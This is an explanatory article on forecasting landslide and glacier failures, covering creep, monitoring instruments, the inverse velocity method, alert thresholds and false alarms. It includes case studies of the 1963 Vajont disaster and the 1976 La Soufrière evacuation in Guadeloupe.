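# Early warning of landslides, glacier collapses and other sudden failures: alert thresholds, false alarms and the decision to evacuate

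## How slopes and glaciers give warning, and what a warning system has to decide

A landslide early warning system combines instruments that measure one unstable slope with an agreed plan for what people will do when the readings change. Engineers run such systems on mountainsides, glaciers, the flanks of volcanoes and the walls of open-pit mines. They can work because many of these masses move measurably for days, months or years before they break away and fall as a whole. The moment of that break is called the failure time, and most research in the field is on forecasting it. Landslides kill more than 4,300 people in an average year, according to figures in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, a review by Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli (2019).

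Agencies that warn a whole region mostly monitor rainfall and compare it with amounts that have set off landslides before. Rainfall is weak evidence about any one slope. In one survey that Intrieri and colleagues cite, only 4.2% of the rainfall-based methods applied to single slopes. Forecasters concerned about one mountainside measure its movement.

### How rock, soil and ice deform before they break

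A block of rock under a load slightly too small to crush it will keep deforming for hours or months, and may then break. This slow deformation under a steady load is called creep, and textbooks divide it into three stages. In primary creep, the block deforms quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In secondary creep, it deforms at a roughly constant speed. In accelerating creep (also called tertiary creep), it deforms faster and faster until it breaks. Slopes and glaciers are always under the load of their own weight, and many of them follow a similar pattern over weeks, years or centuries.

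The final acceleration comes from a feedback in which damage causes more damage. A crack concentrates stress at its tip, and as the crack lengthens, the stress rises and the crack grows faster. Each part that breaks also shifts its load onto its neighbours. Faillettaz (2026), in *A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities*, describes the same sequence in rock, soil and ice: small cracks open at the weakest spots, the load shifts, more cracks open nearby, and eventually the damage joins into a surface on which the whole mass can slide. How much notice people get depends partly on the material. Hard rock and cold ice tend to break after little deformation, while many soils, and ice near its melting point, deform much more first.

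Some researchers doubt that the steady middle stage is a separate stage. Lei and Sornette (2026), in *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems*, focus on the moment of lowest speed, when movement stops slowing down and starts speeding up. They collected records from landslides, rockfalls, glaciers and laboratory samples of rock, glass, paper and composites. For each one, they compared the time it took to reach its lowest speed with the time it took to fail. The failure time was about 1.53 times the time of lowest speed, across durations that differ by a factor of roughly 100,000.

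A forecaster with such a rule could name a date before the acceleration had become obvious. But a trend fitted over so wide a range can be far off for a single case. One of their own samples, a piece of basalt from Etna, reached its lowest speed after 710 minutes. The rule gives a failure time of about 1,090 minutes, but the sample broke at 1,480. On a real slope, the forecaster also has to decide when to start the clock, because a storm can set off a new burst of movement and restart the sequence. Lei and Sornette accept that restarting the clock after every such burst will inevitably produce false alarms.

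### Why a slope can speed up and then settle

Water causes much of the confusion about whether a moving slope will collapse. A slope stays up largely through friction on its potential sliding surface, and friction depends on how hard the upper mass presses on the lower. Water in the pores and cracks carries part of the weight, so when its pressure rises, friction falls and the slope moves faster. Heavy rain, melting snow or a changing reservoir level at the foot of the slope can have this effect. When the water drains, friction recovers and the slope slows, often without collapsing.

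The Rütan dei Sass rockslide, 10 million cubic metres of rock above the Val Canaria in southern Switzerland, is an extreme case. Surveyors have measured it since 1992, and it usually creeps a few centimetres a year. But after long heavy rain it can move 50 to 80 centimetres in a day, as Strozzi, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring the displacement of large alpine rock slope instabilities*. By 2023 and 2024 it had slowed to 20 to 30 centimetres a year. The slope has therefore moved as far in one day as it normally does in a decade or more, yet most of the rock has not fallen.

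In *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements*, Lei and Sornette (2024) studied why one storm sets off a burst of movement when a similar storm does nothing. They used ten years of data from Preonzo, a Swiss slope that moved in steps for years and collapsed in May 2012. They model the slope as a set of blocks in which each moving block later sets, on average, n others moving. If n is well below 1, a burst of movement dies out quickly. If n is close to 1, it fades slowly. If n rises above 1, the movement keeps growing and the slope heads for collapse.

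The theory predicts two rates of fading after rain or another outside push, both set by a single parameter, and the 41 cleanest bursts at Preonzo fell into two groups close to the predicted values. According to the theory, the same rain has different effects because the slope is sometimes close to n = 1 and sometimes further from it. In the last month or two before the collapse, the slope moved at medium and high speeds more often. This evidence comes from one slope whose collapse was already known when the data were analysed, so it supports the theory but doesn't show that anyone could have used it at the time.

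The time between the rain and the collapse also varies widely. *Frictional timescales and the impact of climate change-driven extreme weather* (2026) simulates rain-triggered landslides in Mizoram, north-east India. In the simulations, the slope speeds up as soon as the water pressure rises, and then accelerates towards failure. Several days of slow creep separate these two phases on some slopes, but on others the phases merge and the speed increases a hundred-million-fold within hours. The friction timescale that governs the slow phase ranged from about 15 hours to about ten weeks. It depends on properties of the sliding surface that monitoring teams seldom know in advance.

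Some masses fall with no measurable precursor. Faillettaz lists slides along existing flat cracks, very quick brittle breaks, and collapses triggered by earthquakes. He cautions that a missing precursor may only mean that nobody had the right instrument in the right place.

### What the instruments measure, and what they miss

Most instruments on a slope measure movement at the surface. The table draws mainly on Strozzi and colleagues and on the survey by Casagli, Guzzetti and colleagues (2017) in *Hydrological Risk*, a chapter of a European Commission report on disasters.

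| Instrument | What it measures | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Extensometer, crackmeter | Distance between two points, often across an open crack | Covers one line only; someone has to install it on the moving ground |
| Total station (surveying instrument) | Position of reflectors on the slope, in three dimensions | Covers only the points with reflectors; needs a clear view |
| GPS receiver | Its own position, in three dimensions | One point per receiver |
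| Inclinometer | Deformation at depth along a borehole | One borehole per site; strong movement destroys it |
| Ground radar | Change in distance over a whole slope face, to the millimetre, every few minutes | Misses movement across the line of sight |
| Satellite radar | Change in distance over whole regions, to the millimetre at best | Snow, vegetation, steep terrain, and days between passes |
| Camera | Visible change, such as widening cracks or falling blocks | Darkness and cloud |
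| Seismometer | Ground vibration from cracking or falling rock | Weak signals fade with distance; causes are hard to separate |
| Piezometer | Water pressure in the ground | One point per sensor |

Radar interferometry, the technique behind both radar rows, compares the echoes from two passes to measure how far the ground has moved between them. Satellites do this cheaply over entire mountain ranges and are very good at finding slopes that nobody had suspected, but they are poor at following a slope in its last days. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites return every 6 or 12 days and use a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres. The echo shows only where in the wave cycle the ground lies, so the reading becomes ambiguous if the ground moves more than a few centimetres between passes. The satellites also barely detect movement to the north or south, which runs along their track. Satellites with a longer wavelength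 of about 23.5 centimetres, such as NISAR, which NASA and the Indian space agency launched in July 2025, can follow faster movement and work better over vegetation. Even so, Strozzi and colleagues call ground-based methods the only option for continuous warning on a slope that threatens people.

Every instrument in the table measures either a cause or a consequence of the damage inside the slope. Seismometers come closest to measuring the damage itself because they record small cracks as they open, but they detect only cracks near the sensor, and they also pick up vibrations from wind, traffic and small rockfalls. Faillettaz argues for combining several kinds of instrument, because a simultaneous rise in cracking, water pressure and speed is harder to explain away than a rise in any one of them.

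### The inverse velocity method

In the 1960s, Japanese engineers made the first practical attempts to predict when a slope would fail from how fast it was moving. Saito and a colleague linked the steady speed of secondary creep to the time remaining before failure, and Saito later had more success with accelerating creep. For *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall* (1985), Fukuzono built large model slopes of loam and sand, poured artificial rain on them until they collapsed, and recorded the surface movement with extensometers. In the final stage, the logarithm of the acceleration rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the speed. The volcanologist Barry Voight extended the rule in 1988 and 1989 to other materials and other measurements, including the swelling of volcanoes.

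With v for speed and t for time, the rule is

dv/dt = A · v^α

where A and α (alpha) are constants that the forecaster fits to the record. In words, acceleration equals A times the speed to the power α. Suppose α is 2. Dividing both sides by v² gives

(1/v²) · dv/dt = A

The left-hand side is the rate at which 1/v falls, because the derivative of 1/v is −(1/v²) · dv/dt. So 1/v drops by the same amount every day, and a plot of 1/v against time is a straight line sloping downwards. If tf is the time at which the line reaches zero, then

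1/v = A(tf − t)

The formula gives an infinite speed at tf, which the forecaster takes as the failure time. This approach, the inverse velocity method, is attractive because anyone with a ruler can use it. The forecaster plots one divided by the speed against time, extends the line, and reads the date where it meets the time axis.

For other values of α above 1, the plot is a curve that still reaches zero at tf. A straight line fitted to the latest points of this curve gives a wrong date, because it predicts a remaining time of (α − 1) times the true one. With ten days left, the line predicts five days for a slope with α = 1.5 and twelve days for a slope with α = 2.2. An α above 2 is the dangerous case, since the forecast date is too late. If α is 1 or less, 1/v never reaches zero and the formula gives no failure time. In the table that Intrieri and colleagues compiled, four landslides have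 an α below 1, between 0.62 and 0.92, all on cut slopes covered with sprayed concrete. The Vajont landslide in Italy had an α of 1.0 three years before it failed, and of 2 close to the failure.

In Fukuzono's experiments α usually lay between 1.5 and 2.2, and most of the landslides that Intrieri and colleagues tabulate have values close to 2. *Prediction of Failure Time of a Slope by Reciprocal of Mean Velocity* (Fukuzono, 1990) gives less support for α = 2. It sorts 51 failures in soil, rock, ice and metal into 90 stages of movement. The plot of 1/v was straight, as it is when α is 2, in 52% of the stages. It was curved but headed for zero in 30%, and followed a form that never reaches zero in 18%. Among the field cases in rock and soil, only 8 of 18 stages were straight. A straight line is therefore a reasonable default, but forecasters who use it have to keep checking whether the plot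 is starting to curve.

Voight raised a more basic objection. No slope reaches infinite speed, so the real collapse must come before tf, and a forecast that takes tf as the time of collapse errs on the unsafe side. Fukuzono answered that in some of his experiments the line flattened slightly just before the end, so the collapse came a little after the forecast time, which is the safe side. In one run this final stage lasted about 15 seconds out of 40 minutes, which hardly matters for a decision that takes hours.

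### A worked example

A slope moves at 10 mm/day on day 0 and at 20 mm/day on day 5. Its inverse speed, 1/v, has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 days per millimetre in those five days. At that rate it will reach zero in another five days, so the forecast failure time is day 10.

If the instrument is slightly off and reads 16 mm/day on day 5, the inverse speed is 0.0625. That is a drop of only 0.0375 since day 0, so the line takes more than eight further days to reach zero.

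| Speed read on day 5 | 1/v (days per mm) | Forecast failure time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 mm/day | 0.042 | about day 8.6 |
| 20 mm/day (correct) | 0.050 | day 10 |
| 16 mm/day | 0.0625 | about day 13.3 |

An error of 4 mm/day can move the forecast date more than three days later or less than a day and a half earlier, so the larger shift makes people think they have more time than they do. The same error matters much less later on. By day 8 the slope is moving at 50 mm/day, and if the team reads 46, the line from day 5 still gives day 10.3. Forecasts improve as the slope speeds up, but less time is left to act on them.

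In practice, teams smooth the readings. Instruments record positions, so each speed is an average over the time between two readings. Fukuzono calculated that a six-hour gap one day before failure distorts 1/v by only about 1%. Averaging over longer periods removes more noise but makes the team slower to notice a real change. As one remedy, Intrieri and colleagues describe predicting one failure date from a short average and another from a long average, then treating the period between the two dates, with a margin on either side, as the window in which failure is most likely.

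Practitioners disagree about how much weight to give the newest reading. Rose and Hungr, who applied the method in mines, advise constant updating and distrust long-range forecasts. Intrieri and Gigli compared past failures and found that the latest forecasts were not necessarily the most accurate, and that averaging all forecasts made since the acceleration began could give a better result.

Nearly all of this experience comes from back-analysis, which applies the method to a failure whose date is already known. A prospective forecast uses only data from before the failure and is much harder, because someone has to decide without hindsight when the acceleration began and whether it will last. One study of open-pit mines, covered in the review by Intrieri and colleagues, included four slopes that accelerated much like the failing ones but did not fail. A line that fits one famous failure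 well does not show how often the methods succeed across many slopes.

### Forecasting a failure and detecting one

People often use "early warning" for both a forecast made before a failure and an alarm set off by the failure itself. *Monitoring and prediction in early warning systems for rapid mass movements* (Stähli, Sättele and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes warning systems, which look for changes that come before the release, from alarm systems, which detect an event already under way.

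The Illgraben, a gully in the Swiss canton of Valais, has an alarm system for debris flows, which are fast slurries of mud, water and boulders. Sensors high in the catchment detect ground vibration and a sudden rise in the flow. Lights and sirens then go off where paths cross the channel further down, and local hazard managers get a text message. Because the flow has already started, there is little doubt about the danger, but there is also little time. A flow moving at 10 metres a second covers two kilometres in just over three minutes, which is enough time for a walker to leave the stream bed but far too little to evacuate a village.

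Lead time is the time between the warning and the failure. An alarm like the one at Illgraben gives only the short time between detection and the arrival of the mass. Forecasts based on slow movement can give days or weeks of warning, but the failure may not come at all. For road and rail operators, a detection alarm and a red light are often enough. A community below a large unstable mass usually needs a forecast, but if the mass gives no measurable sign beforehand, a detection alarm is the only warning possible.

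### Thresholds, false alarms and missed events

Readings come in every few minutes, too often for a team to discuss each one. Teams therefore agree in advance on alert thresholds, which are values of speed, acceleration or forecast failure time that trigger a set response when the slope crosses them. Several thresholds form a scale of alert levels, often colour-coded, each with its own agreed actions. Casagli and colleagues say systems usually have one to five levels. At the lowest level, a technician checks whether the sensor is working and whether nearby sensors give similar readings. At higher levels, geologists and local officials confer, and the top level can mean sirens and evacuation.

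A warning system has four possible outcomes. A warning is a hit if the slope fails while people are out of the way. It is a false alarm if the slope settles and officials lift the warning, even if the slope collapses a year later. If the slope does damage and no warning came in time, the result is a missed event. The fourth outcome, no warning and no failure, occurs on most days.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends partly on the threshold, as an invented example shows. In each of nine springs, snowmelt speeds up a slope, which then slows again. Its peak speeds are 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 mm/day. In the tenth spring the slope accelerates as in the worked example and collapses on day 10. The village below needs three days to move its people and livestock out. The table compares a threshold of 20 mm/day, which the slope crosses five days before the collapse, with one of 50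 mm/day, which it crosses two days before.

| | The slope fails | The slope settles |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning in time** | Hit: 1 at 20 mm/day, 0 at 50 mm/day | False alarm: 6 at 20 mm/day, 0 at 50 mm/day |
| **No warning, or too late** | Missed event: 0 at 20 mm/day, 1 at 50 mm/day | Correctly quiet: 3 at 20 mm/day, 9 at 50 mm/day |

The low threshold saves the village after six needless evacuations, while the high one avoids those evacuations but misses the real event. Better instruments or a better forecasting method can reduce both missed events and false alarms, but with a given set of readings, lowering the threshold means fewer missed events and more false alarms. False alarms do harm beyond the lost working days. Faillettaz points out that warnings that come too early or too often lose their credibility, and people who have left home six times for nothing may stay the seventh time.

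In hindsight, the best threshold for this slope is about 33 mm/day, which gives just over three days of lead time and only three false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance. After nine springs, any threshold above 45 mm/day would have produced no false alarms, and no misses because the slope had not yet failed. Engineers often rate a warning system by its probability of detection, the share of real events that it catches. *Reliability and effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) uses this measure. For a slope that fails once, that share is either zero or 100%, and it can be known only after the failure.

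Stähli and colleagues make the same complaint about real systems. Engineers set a local threshold by adjusting it repeatedly against a long record of events, but new systems and those that guard against rare events have no such record. The right value can also change as permafrost thaws or an earlier slide reshapes the slope. Engineers instead rely on expert judgement, records from other slopes, or speeds calculated from the failure law. With ordinary tests, they can check only whether the equipment works. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2016), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, call this technical reliability and treat it separately from inherent reliability, which is how well the system separates a coming event from noise.

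A forecast date and an alert threshold also don't determine how large an area to clear. That depends on the runout, meaning how far and how widely the falling mass travels, and Stähli and colleagues found that many systems include no estimate of it. Officials also have to decide what chance of failure is high enough to justify emptying a village, which they can't do from the readings alone. They have to weigh the burden of evacuating against what it would save, often while the forecast date is still moving by days.

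## Vajont, Italy, 1963: a monitored slope and a town not evacuated

On the night of 9 October 1963, about 270 million cubic metres of rock slid off Monte Toc, in the Italian Alps north of Venice, into the reservoir behind the new Vajont dam. The slide pushed water over the dam, destroying most of Longarone, a town in the valley below, and several villages. *Disastro del Vajont* (Pierobon, 2014), a Padua engineering thesis, gives the death toll as 1,917; other accounts go as high as 2,500. Engineers had known for three years that the slope was moving and had surveyed it daily for most of that time. They had also built a scale model to study the wave a slide would raise.

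### An old landslide above a new reservoir

In March 1959, while the Vajont dam was under construction, several million cubic metres of rock slid into the nearby Pontesei reservoir. The wave killed a worker. SADE, the electricity company that owned both reservoirs, asked Leopold Müller, a rock engineer from Salzburg, to examine the slopes around Vajont. Müller gave the geological survey to Edoardo Semenza, the son of the dam's designer.

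Semenza concluded that a huge prehistoric landslide lay on the north side of Monte Toc and could move again once the lake rose. His report of June 1960, written with Franco Giudici, warned of collapses, especially while the lake level was falling. Senior experts, including the geologist Giorgio Dal Piaz and the geophysicist Pietro Caloi, disagreed. Caloi timed shock waves from small explosions as they passed through the slope and reported solid rock under about 12 metres of debris. When he repeated the survey a year later, he found 100 to 150 metres of broken rock and concluded that the mountain had shattered in the meantime.

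SADE began to fill the reservoir in February 1960. By October the lake surface stood about 640 metres above sea level and the slope was moving at up to 3.5 centimetres a day. An M-shaped crack more than 2 kilometres long had opened across the mountainside, along what would become the upper edge of the 1963 landslide. On 4 November, 700,000 cubic metres broke off the front of the moving mass and slid into the lake in about ten minutes. SADE lowered the lake to 600 metres, and the movement slowed to about a millimetre a day.

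### Steering a landslide with the lake

In February 1961 Müller estimated the moving mass at 200 million cubic metres. He listed ways to stop it, including draining it, cementing it, removing part of it and building a barrier at its foot, but thought that none would solve the problem completely. He expected to find a reliable relation between lake level, rainfall and the slide's speed, which would make it possible to regulate the speed. He thought the front of the slide would then creep over the edge of the gorge and drop into the lake in small pieces, until too little rock remained behind to push it. SADE dug a tunnel through the opposite bank to keep control of the water if the slide cut the lake in two.

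The engineers accepted that the slope might make one last sudden movement. According to *The Vaiont (Vajont) landslide of 1963* (Petley, 2008), they calculated that no water would go over the dam if the rock took more than ten minutes to fill the reservoir.

Müller thought the rock moved because the lake was soaking it for the first time. If so, rock that had already been under water should not move again, and the slope did tend to restart only when the lake passed its previous highest level. SADE refilled the lake slowly from October 1961 and reached 700 metres in late 1962. The water was then more than 50 metres higher than in October 1960, yet the slope moved less than half as fast. SADE lowered the lake again and the slope stopped. The table combines figures from Petley and from Genevois and Ghirotti's *The 1963 Vaiont Landslide* (2005).

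| Date | Lake surface (metres above sea level) | Speed of the slope (cm/day) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | about 640 | 3 to 3.5 |
| January 1961 | 600 | about 0.1 |
| Late 1962 | 700 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Spring 1963 | 650 | almost 0 |
| May 1963 | 696 | up to 0.3 |
| Mid-July 1963 | 705 | 0.5 |
| Mid-August 1963 | 705 | 0.8 |
| Early September 1963 | 710 | about 1, but 3.5 in places |
| Start of October 1963 | falling | 2 to 4 |
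| 9 October 1963 | 700 | 20 |

The slope had twice sped up as the lake rose and stopped after the lake fell. But both times the slope was still strong enough to stop, so these trials couldn't show whether lowering the lake would stop it after further damage to the sliding surface.

### The last weeks

From mid-July to mid-August 1963 SADE held the lake steady, but the slope still sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 centimetres a day. This was already some evidence against the rule, although heavy rain may have contributed to the acceleration. SADE nevertheless raised the lake another 5 metres. In late September it began to lower the water, but the slope kept accelerating.

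The engineers had some reason to wait. In 1962, too, the slope had kept up its speed for some weeks after the lake started to fall. At the start of October 1963 it was moving at 2 to 4 centimetres a day, roughly as fast as in the autumn of 1960, and that time it had settled. An alert threshold based on the highest speed the slope had survived would not have triggered an alert until the last days.

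On 8 October the municipality of Erto e Casso ordered people off the slopes of Monte Toc, but nobody ordered Longarone to leave. Officials saw a danger to the mountainside and the lake shore, and the lake was being lowered to 700 metres, which model tests had rated as safe. The lake was at about that level when the whole slope failed at once, at 22:39 the next evening. A slab 2 kilometres wide and about 250 metres thick crossed the gorge in less than 45 seconds, at 20 to 30 metres a second. The dam held, but the wave passed more than 100 metres above its top and was still about 70 metres high where the gorge opens into the Piave valley, opposite Longarone.

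### How early the date could be read

The speeds from September are enough for a crude inverse velocity forecast. Suppose one point on the slope sped up from 1 to 2 centimetres a day over four weeks. Its inverse speed halved, so a straight line through the two values reaches zero, the forecast time of collapse, after another four weeks, at the end of October. If another point sped up from 1 to 4 centimetres a day, its inverse speed fell by three quarters, and the line reaches zero in a little over nine days, around 10 October. Final speeds of 2 and 4 centimetres a day are both within the range measured at the start of October, so the forecast date depended heavily on the choice of survey marker.

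Voight remarked in 1988 that a plot of inverse speed against time could have given the date of the failure more than ten days ahead. In *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*, Helmstetter, Sornette and colleagues found that the inverse speed of four markers fell in a roughly straight line over the last 70 days. To imitate a prospective forecast, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues, in *Towards Landslide Predictions*, cut the record off at successive dates and used only the data before each cut. Their model of a block sliding under laboratory friction laws predicted the failure time to within a few days from about 20 days beforehand, around 19 September, a week before SADE began to lower the lake. A straight line fitted to the inverse speed gave dates that were too late at first, but in roughly the last ten days it did as well as the block model or better.

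These forecasts still rely a good deal on hindsight. The friction model also allows a slope to speed up and then slide steadily without failing, and this version sometimes fitted the data better. Sornette and colleagues discarded it when forecasting because it gives no failure time. When they fitted distance moved instead of speed, all four markers came out as stable. An engineer in September 1963 would have had to judge whether the slope would fail at all, and the group's other example shows how easily that judgment can be wrong. La Clapière, a slope of about 50 million cubic metres in the French Alps, reached 9 centimetres a day in October 1987. Forecasters using the inverse velocity method predicted collapse between 1988 and 1990, but the slope slowed down and most of it stayed where it was. *Spring-block friction model for landslides* (2024) puts the Vajont failure on day 72 instead of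 day 70, but like other later fits that come within a day or two, it starts from a slope already known to have collapsed.

The way the slope accelerated might have helped to forecast the collapse. Petley (2004), in *The evolution of slope failures*, reports that inverse speed followed a straight line only in the last of Vajont's three accelerations. Pan and Kilburn (2025), in *Controls on rates of slope movement before catastrophic collapse*, treat 1962 and 1963 as a single process. In their reading, the speed grew exponentially during 1962, which corresponds to α = 1 and so gives no failure time. The drawdown that December interrupted the acceleration, which resumed in July and August 1963 once the lake was back at its old level. If they are right, the experiment that convinced SADE it had the slope under control had only paused the acceleration. They conclude that medium-term forecasts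 of such collapses are feasible, though one well-recorded slope is thin evidence for that.

### The wave tests

With a correct date for the slide, officials would have known when to clear the mountain, but to know that Longarone was in danger, they also needed to know what the slide would do to the lake. SADE had asked Augusto Ghetti, a professor of hydraulics at Padua, to study that question. In 1961 and 1962, he used a model at Nove that reproduced the whole reservoir at 1:200 scale.

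In the first tests, gravel ran down a sloping board into the water. After watching one, Semenza objected that loose gravel hit the water quite differently from a compact mass. For the second series of 17 tests, Ghetti's team built a curved sliding surface from Semenza's profiles, put rigid partitions in the gravel and pulled it down with a tractor so they could set its speed. Motion in a model this size takes about one-fourteenth as long as at full scale, so a slide that would last one minute in reality took 4.24 seconds.

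SADE had suggested that the slide in Ghetti's model should take eight to ten minutes to fall. The company put the fall at Pontesei at eight minutes, but its site engineer at Vajont put it at under three. Ghetti tested times down to about a minute. In his worst case with the lake at 700 metres, one half of the slide fell in three minutes and, after a pause, the other half fell in one. The wave was 27 metres high at the dam, where the crest was 25 metres above the lake, and 21,000 cubic metres of water spilled over. Ghetti concluded that 700 metres was a level of "absolute safety" even in the most catastrophic foreseeable slide. He also recommended extending the model downstream to the Piave before anyone allowed a higher lake. In September 1963 the lake stood at 710 metres.

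In *3D Simulation of Vajont Disaster. Part 2*, Franci, Cremonesi and colleagues identified the harmful assumptions by changing them one at a time in a computer simulation.

| Case, with the lake at 700 metres | Duration of the slide | Wave at the dam, above lake level |
|---|---|---|
| Ghetti's worst test: gravel, two halves in turn | 180 s and 60 s | 27 m |
| Simulation: western half only, gravel | 250 s | 15 m |
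| Simulation: western half only, rock on a weak surface | 35 s | 75 m |
| Simulation: whole slide, rock on a weak surface | 35 s | 125 m |

In the tests, replacing gravel with rock on a slippery base made the wave five times higher, while doubling the volume of rock made it only two thirds higher. The tests were wrong mainly about the slide's speed. SADE's instructions had put the volume entering the lake at no more than 40 to 50 million cubic metres, which Pierobon considers roughly correct because much of the slide never entered the water.

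Franci and colleagues also simulated the slide with a lower lake. Even with the lake at 625 metres, water poured over the dam at a peak of 23,000 cubic metres a second, about ten times the peak in Ghetti's worst test. They assumed that the same mass would have fallen at any lake level, which is doubtful because a lower lake might have left the slope standing. But once the whole mass was moving, lowering the lake by a few metres could not have protected the valley.

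Forecasting when a slope will fail therefore takes different evidence from forecasting what the failure will do. The slope's creep can indicate the timing. The effects depend on the slope's speed after it breaks, which at Vajont was about ten million times the highest speed in the survey record. At Blatten, Switzerland, in 2025, the evacuation came in time, but the runout was larger than expected.

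### Why the slope moved so fast

Most researchers now agree that the mass slid on layers of clay 5 to 15 centimetres thick within the limestone. Müller denied in 1968 that such layers existed, and the question stayed open until 1985. The clay explains why the slope was weak, but not by itself how a slope moving at 20 centimetres a day reached 20 metres a second.

One explanation for the slide's final speed is that friction heated the water trapped in the clay, raising its pressure, perhaps until it turned to steam, and the slab rode on a cushion with little resistance. Another is that the sliding surface weakened as it sheared faster. In laboratory tests by Tika and Hutchinson, two samples from that surface lost up to 60% of their remaining strength when sheared faster than 100 millimetres a minute. Both mechanisms could account for the final speed, but they need a slide that is already moving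 quickly. The shear rate in the tests is equivalent to 144 metres a day, some 700 times faster than Monte Toc was moving on its last day.

Kilburn and Petley (2003), in *Forecasting giant, catastrophic slope collapse*, instead attribute the collapse to cracking in the rock. In their account, the cracking drives the accelerating creep and ends in an abrupt drop in resistance. This covers both the slow acceleration and the sudden release, and it gives a physical reason for the straight line in the inverse velocity plot. Heat or weakening clay could have taken over once the slab was loose, so the explanations need not exclude one another.

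Researchers also disagree about the final drawdown. In Petley's 2008 account, it made the slope less stable because water left in the jointed limestone pushed outwards as it drained. *Influence of filling–drawdown cycles of the Vajont reservoir on Mt. Toc slope* (Paronuzzi, Rigo and Bolla, 2013) calculated that the broken rock drained easily, so the slope became less stable as the lake rose and more stable as it fell. To explain a collapse during a drawdown, the paper adds the gradual failure of the rock that held back the slide's north-eastern side. Hendron and Patton argued in 1985 that rain falling higher up Monte Toc raised the water pressure beneath the clay, where the lake level had less influence. If so, SADE was controlling only one of the two sources of water, the lake.

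### Who was responsible

The official inquiries contradicted each other. In January 1964 a government commission found that SADE had known of the dangers and had hidden data from the authorities that supervised it. A parliamentary commission concluded the next year that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. For the criminal case, a first panel of experts found that nobody's conduct had caused the disaster. The investigating judge was not persuaded and appointed a second panel, which reported in 1967 that SADE was responsible and that the slope's movements in September 1963 were signs of an imminent catastrophe.

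In December 1969 the trial court in L'Aquila convicted three engineers, Biadene, Batini and Violin, of manslaughter for failing to evacuate people from 6 October, when the slide began its last acceleration. It acquitted Biadene and Batini of having foreseen the landslide and the flood, and it cleared Ghetti entirely. In 1970 the appeal court held that both events had been foreseen, but convicted only Biadene, a SADE engineer, and Sensidoni, who headed the dam service at the Ministry of Public Works. In March 1971, two weeks before the time limit for prosecution ran out, Italy's highest court upheld the verdict and cut the sentences to five years for Biadene and three years and eight months for Sensidoni, with three years of each sentence remitted.

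## Guadeloupe 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz 1985: when the odds justify an evacuation

At the first Vajont trial, the court convicted engineers for failing to order an evacuation. In August 1976 the prefect of Guadeloupe, the French state's chief official on the Caribbean island, ordered the evacuation of more than 70,000 people from the slopes of the volcano La Soufrière, but the large eruption he feared did not happen. In November 1985 officials in Colombia had a map of the mudflow danger below the volcano Nevado del Ruiz and several hours of warning signs, but they did not evacuate the town of Armero, and about 22,000 people died there. Volcanoes and slopes fail differently, but in both cases officials must decide how likely a disaster has to be to justify evacuating a town.

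### Guadeloupe: 73,600 people ordered out

From 1956 to mid-1975, instruments recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month under La Soufrière. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a dated record of what followed. The monthly count reached 607 in March 1976 and 668 in June. On 8 July an explosion opened a 400-metre fracture in the summit and darkened the area for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order.

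The explosion was phreatic, meaning that hot rock turned groundwater to steam and the steam hurled out old rock. Most phreatic explosions are small, but this one raised fears that magma was rising underneath. In 1902 a magmatic eruption on nearby Martinique had destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre with a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash.

Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcanology service of the Paris geophysics institute, put the chance of an eruption within several days at almost nil and told people to go home (Tazieff 1976, *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière*). The ash contained no fresh lava, and the water spurting from the vents had become much less acid within three days. The earthquakes started at least a kilometre down, so he reckoned any magma was months or years from the surface. No eruption in the volcano's historical record had been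 violent. If an eruption did begin, he expected at least two days between the first signs and a dangerous climax.

However, the historical record began only when European settlers arrived in 1635, and later dating puts an explosive magmatic eruption, with a collapse of part of the mountain, at about 1530. Earlier steam eruptions had also not followed a year of increasing earthquakes. Before leaving for Ecuador, Tazieff himself listed the continuing earthquakes and the sulphurous gas as reasons for caution.

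The earthquakes increased. On 10 August the seismologist Tomblin, who headed the research unit in Trinidad that studies the region's volcanoes, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which gives a combined probability of 12.5%. Two days later, scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would mean that new magma had reached the vents. On 15 August Tomblin, Feuillard, who ran the local observatory, and Brousse, who led the government's scientific committee, told officials that the process was irreversible. The prefect ordered all 73,600 people out of the danger area. Some 33,600 had already gone, and the other 40,000, apart from about 2,000 who refused to go, left without injury by nine that evening. The next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

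He had political reasons for caution too. According to Beauducel (2008), the French president had demanded "zero fatality" that spring.

Tazieff came back at the end of August, contradicted Brousse and said that people could safely return to work by day. On 30 August the second-largest explosion of the crisis injured him at the summit, where he was with other scientists, including Claude Allègre, the new director of the Paris institute. A week later Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff proposing to abolish Tazieff's service, which he called skeletal. Allègre and a colleague then reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic reading. The institute dismissed Tazieff from his post in October, and in November he and Allègre argued on national television.

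*Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States* (Komorowski, Morin and colleagues, 2017) describes how the authorities wanted one clear answer from the scientists, who often bypassed them and spoke directly to the public. A subcommittee of the volcanologists' international association later drew up rules for such situations. *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* warns that friction between scientists can seriously distract from both the humanitarian and the scientific work.

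The glass turned out to come from the pumice of the 1530 eruption. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation, judged the remaining risk low and recommended that people return. Residents of some outer districts had been sleeping at home since October. For the others the evacuation officially ended on 15 December, four months after the order, although many did not want to go back while ash was still falling. The last of 26 steam explosions came in March 1977, and the eruption killed nobody.

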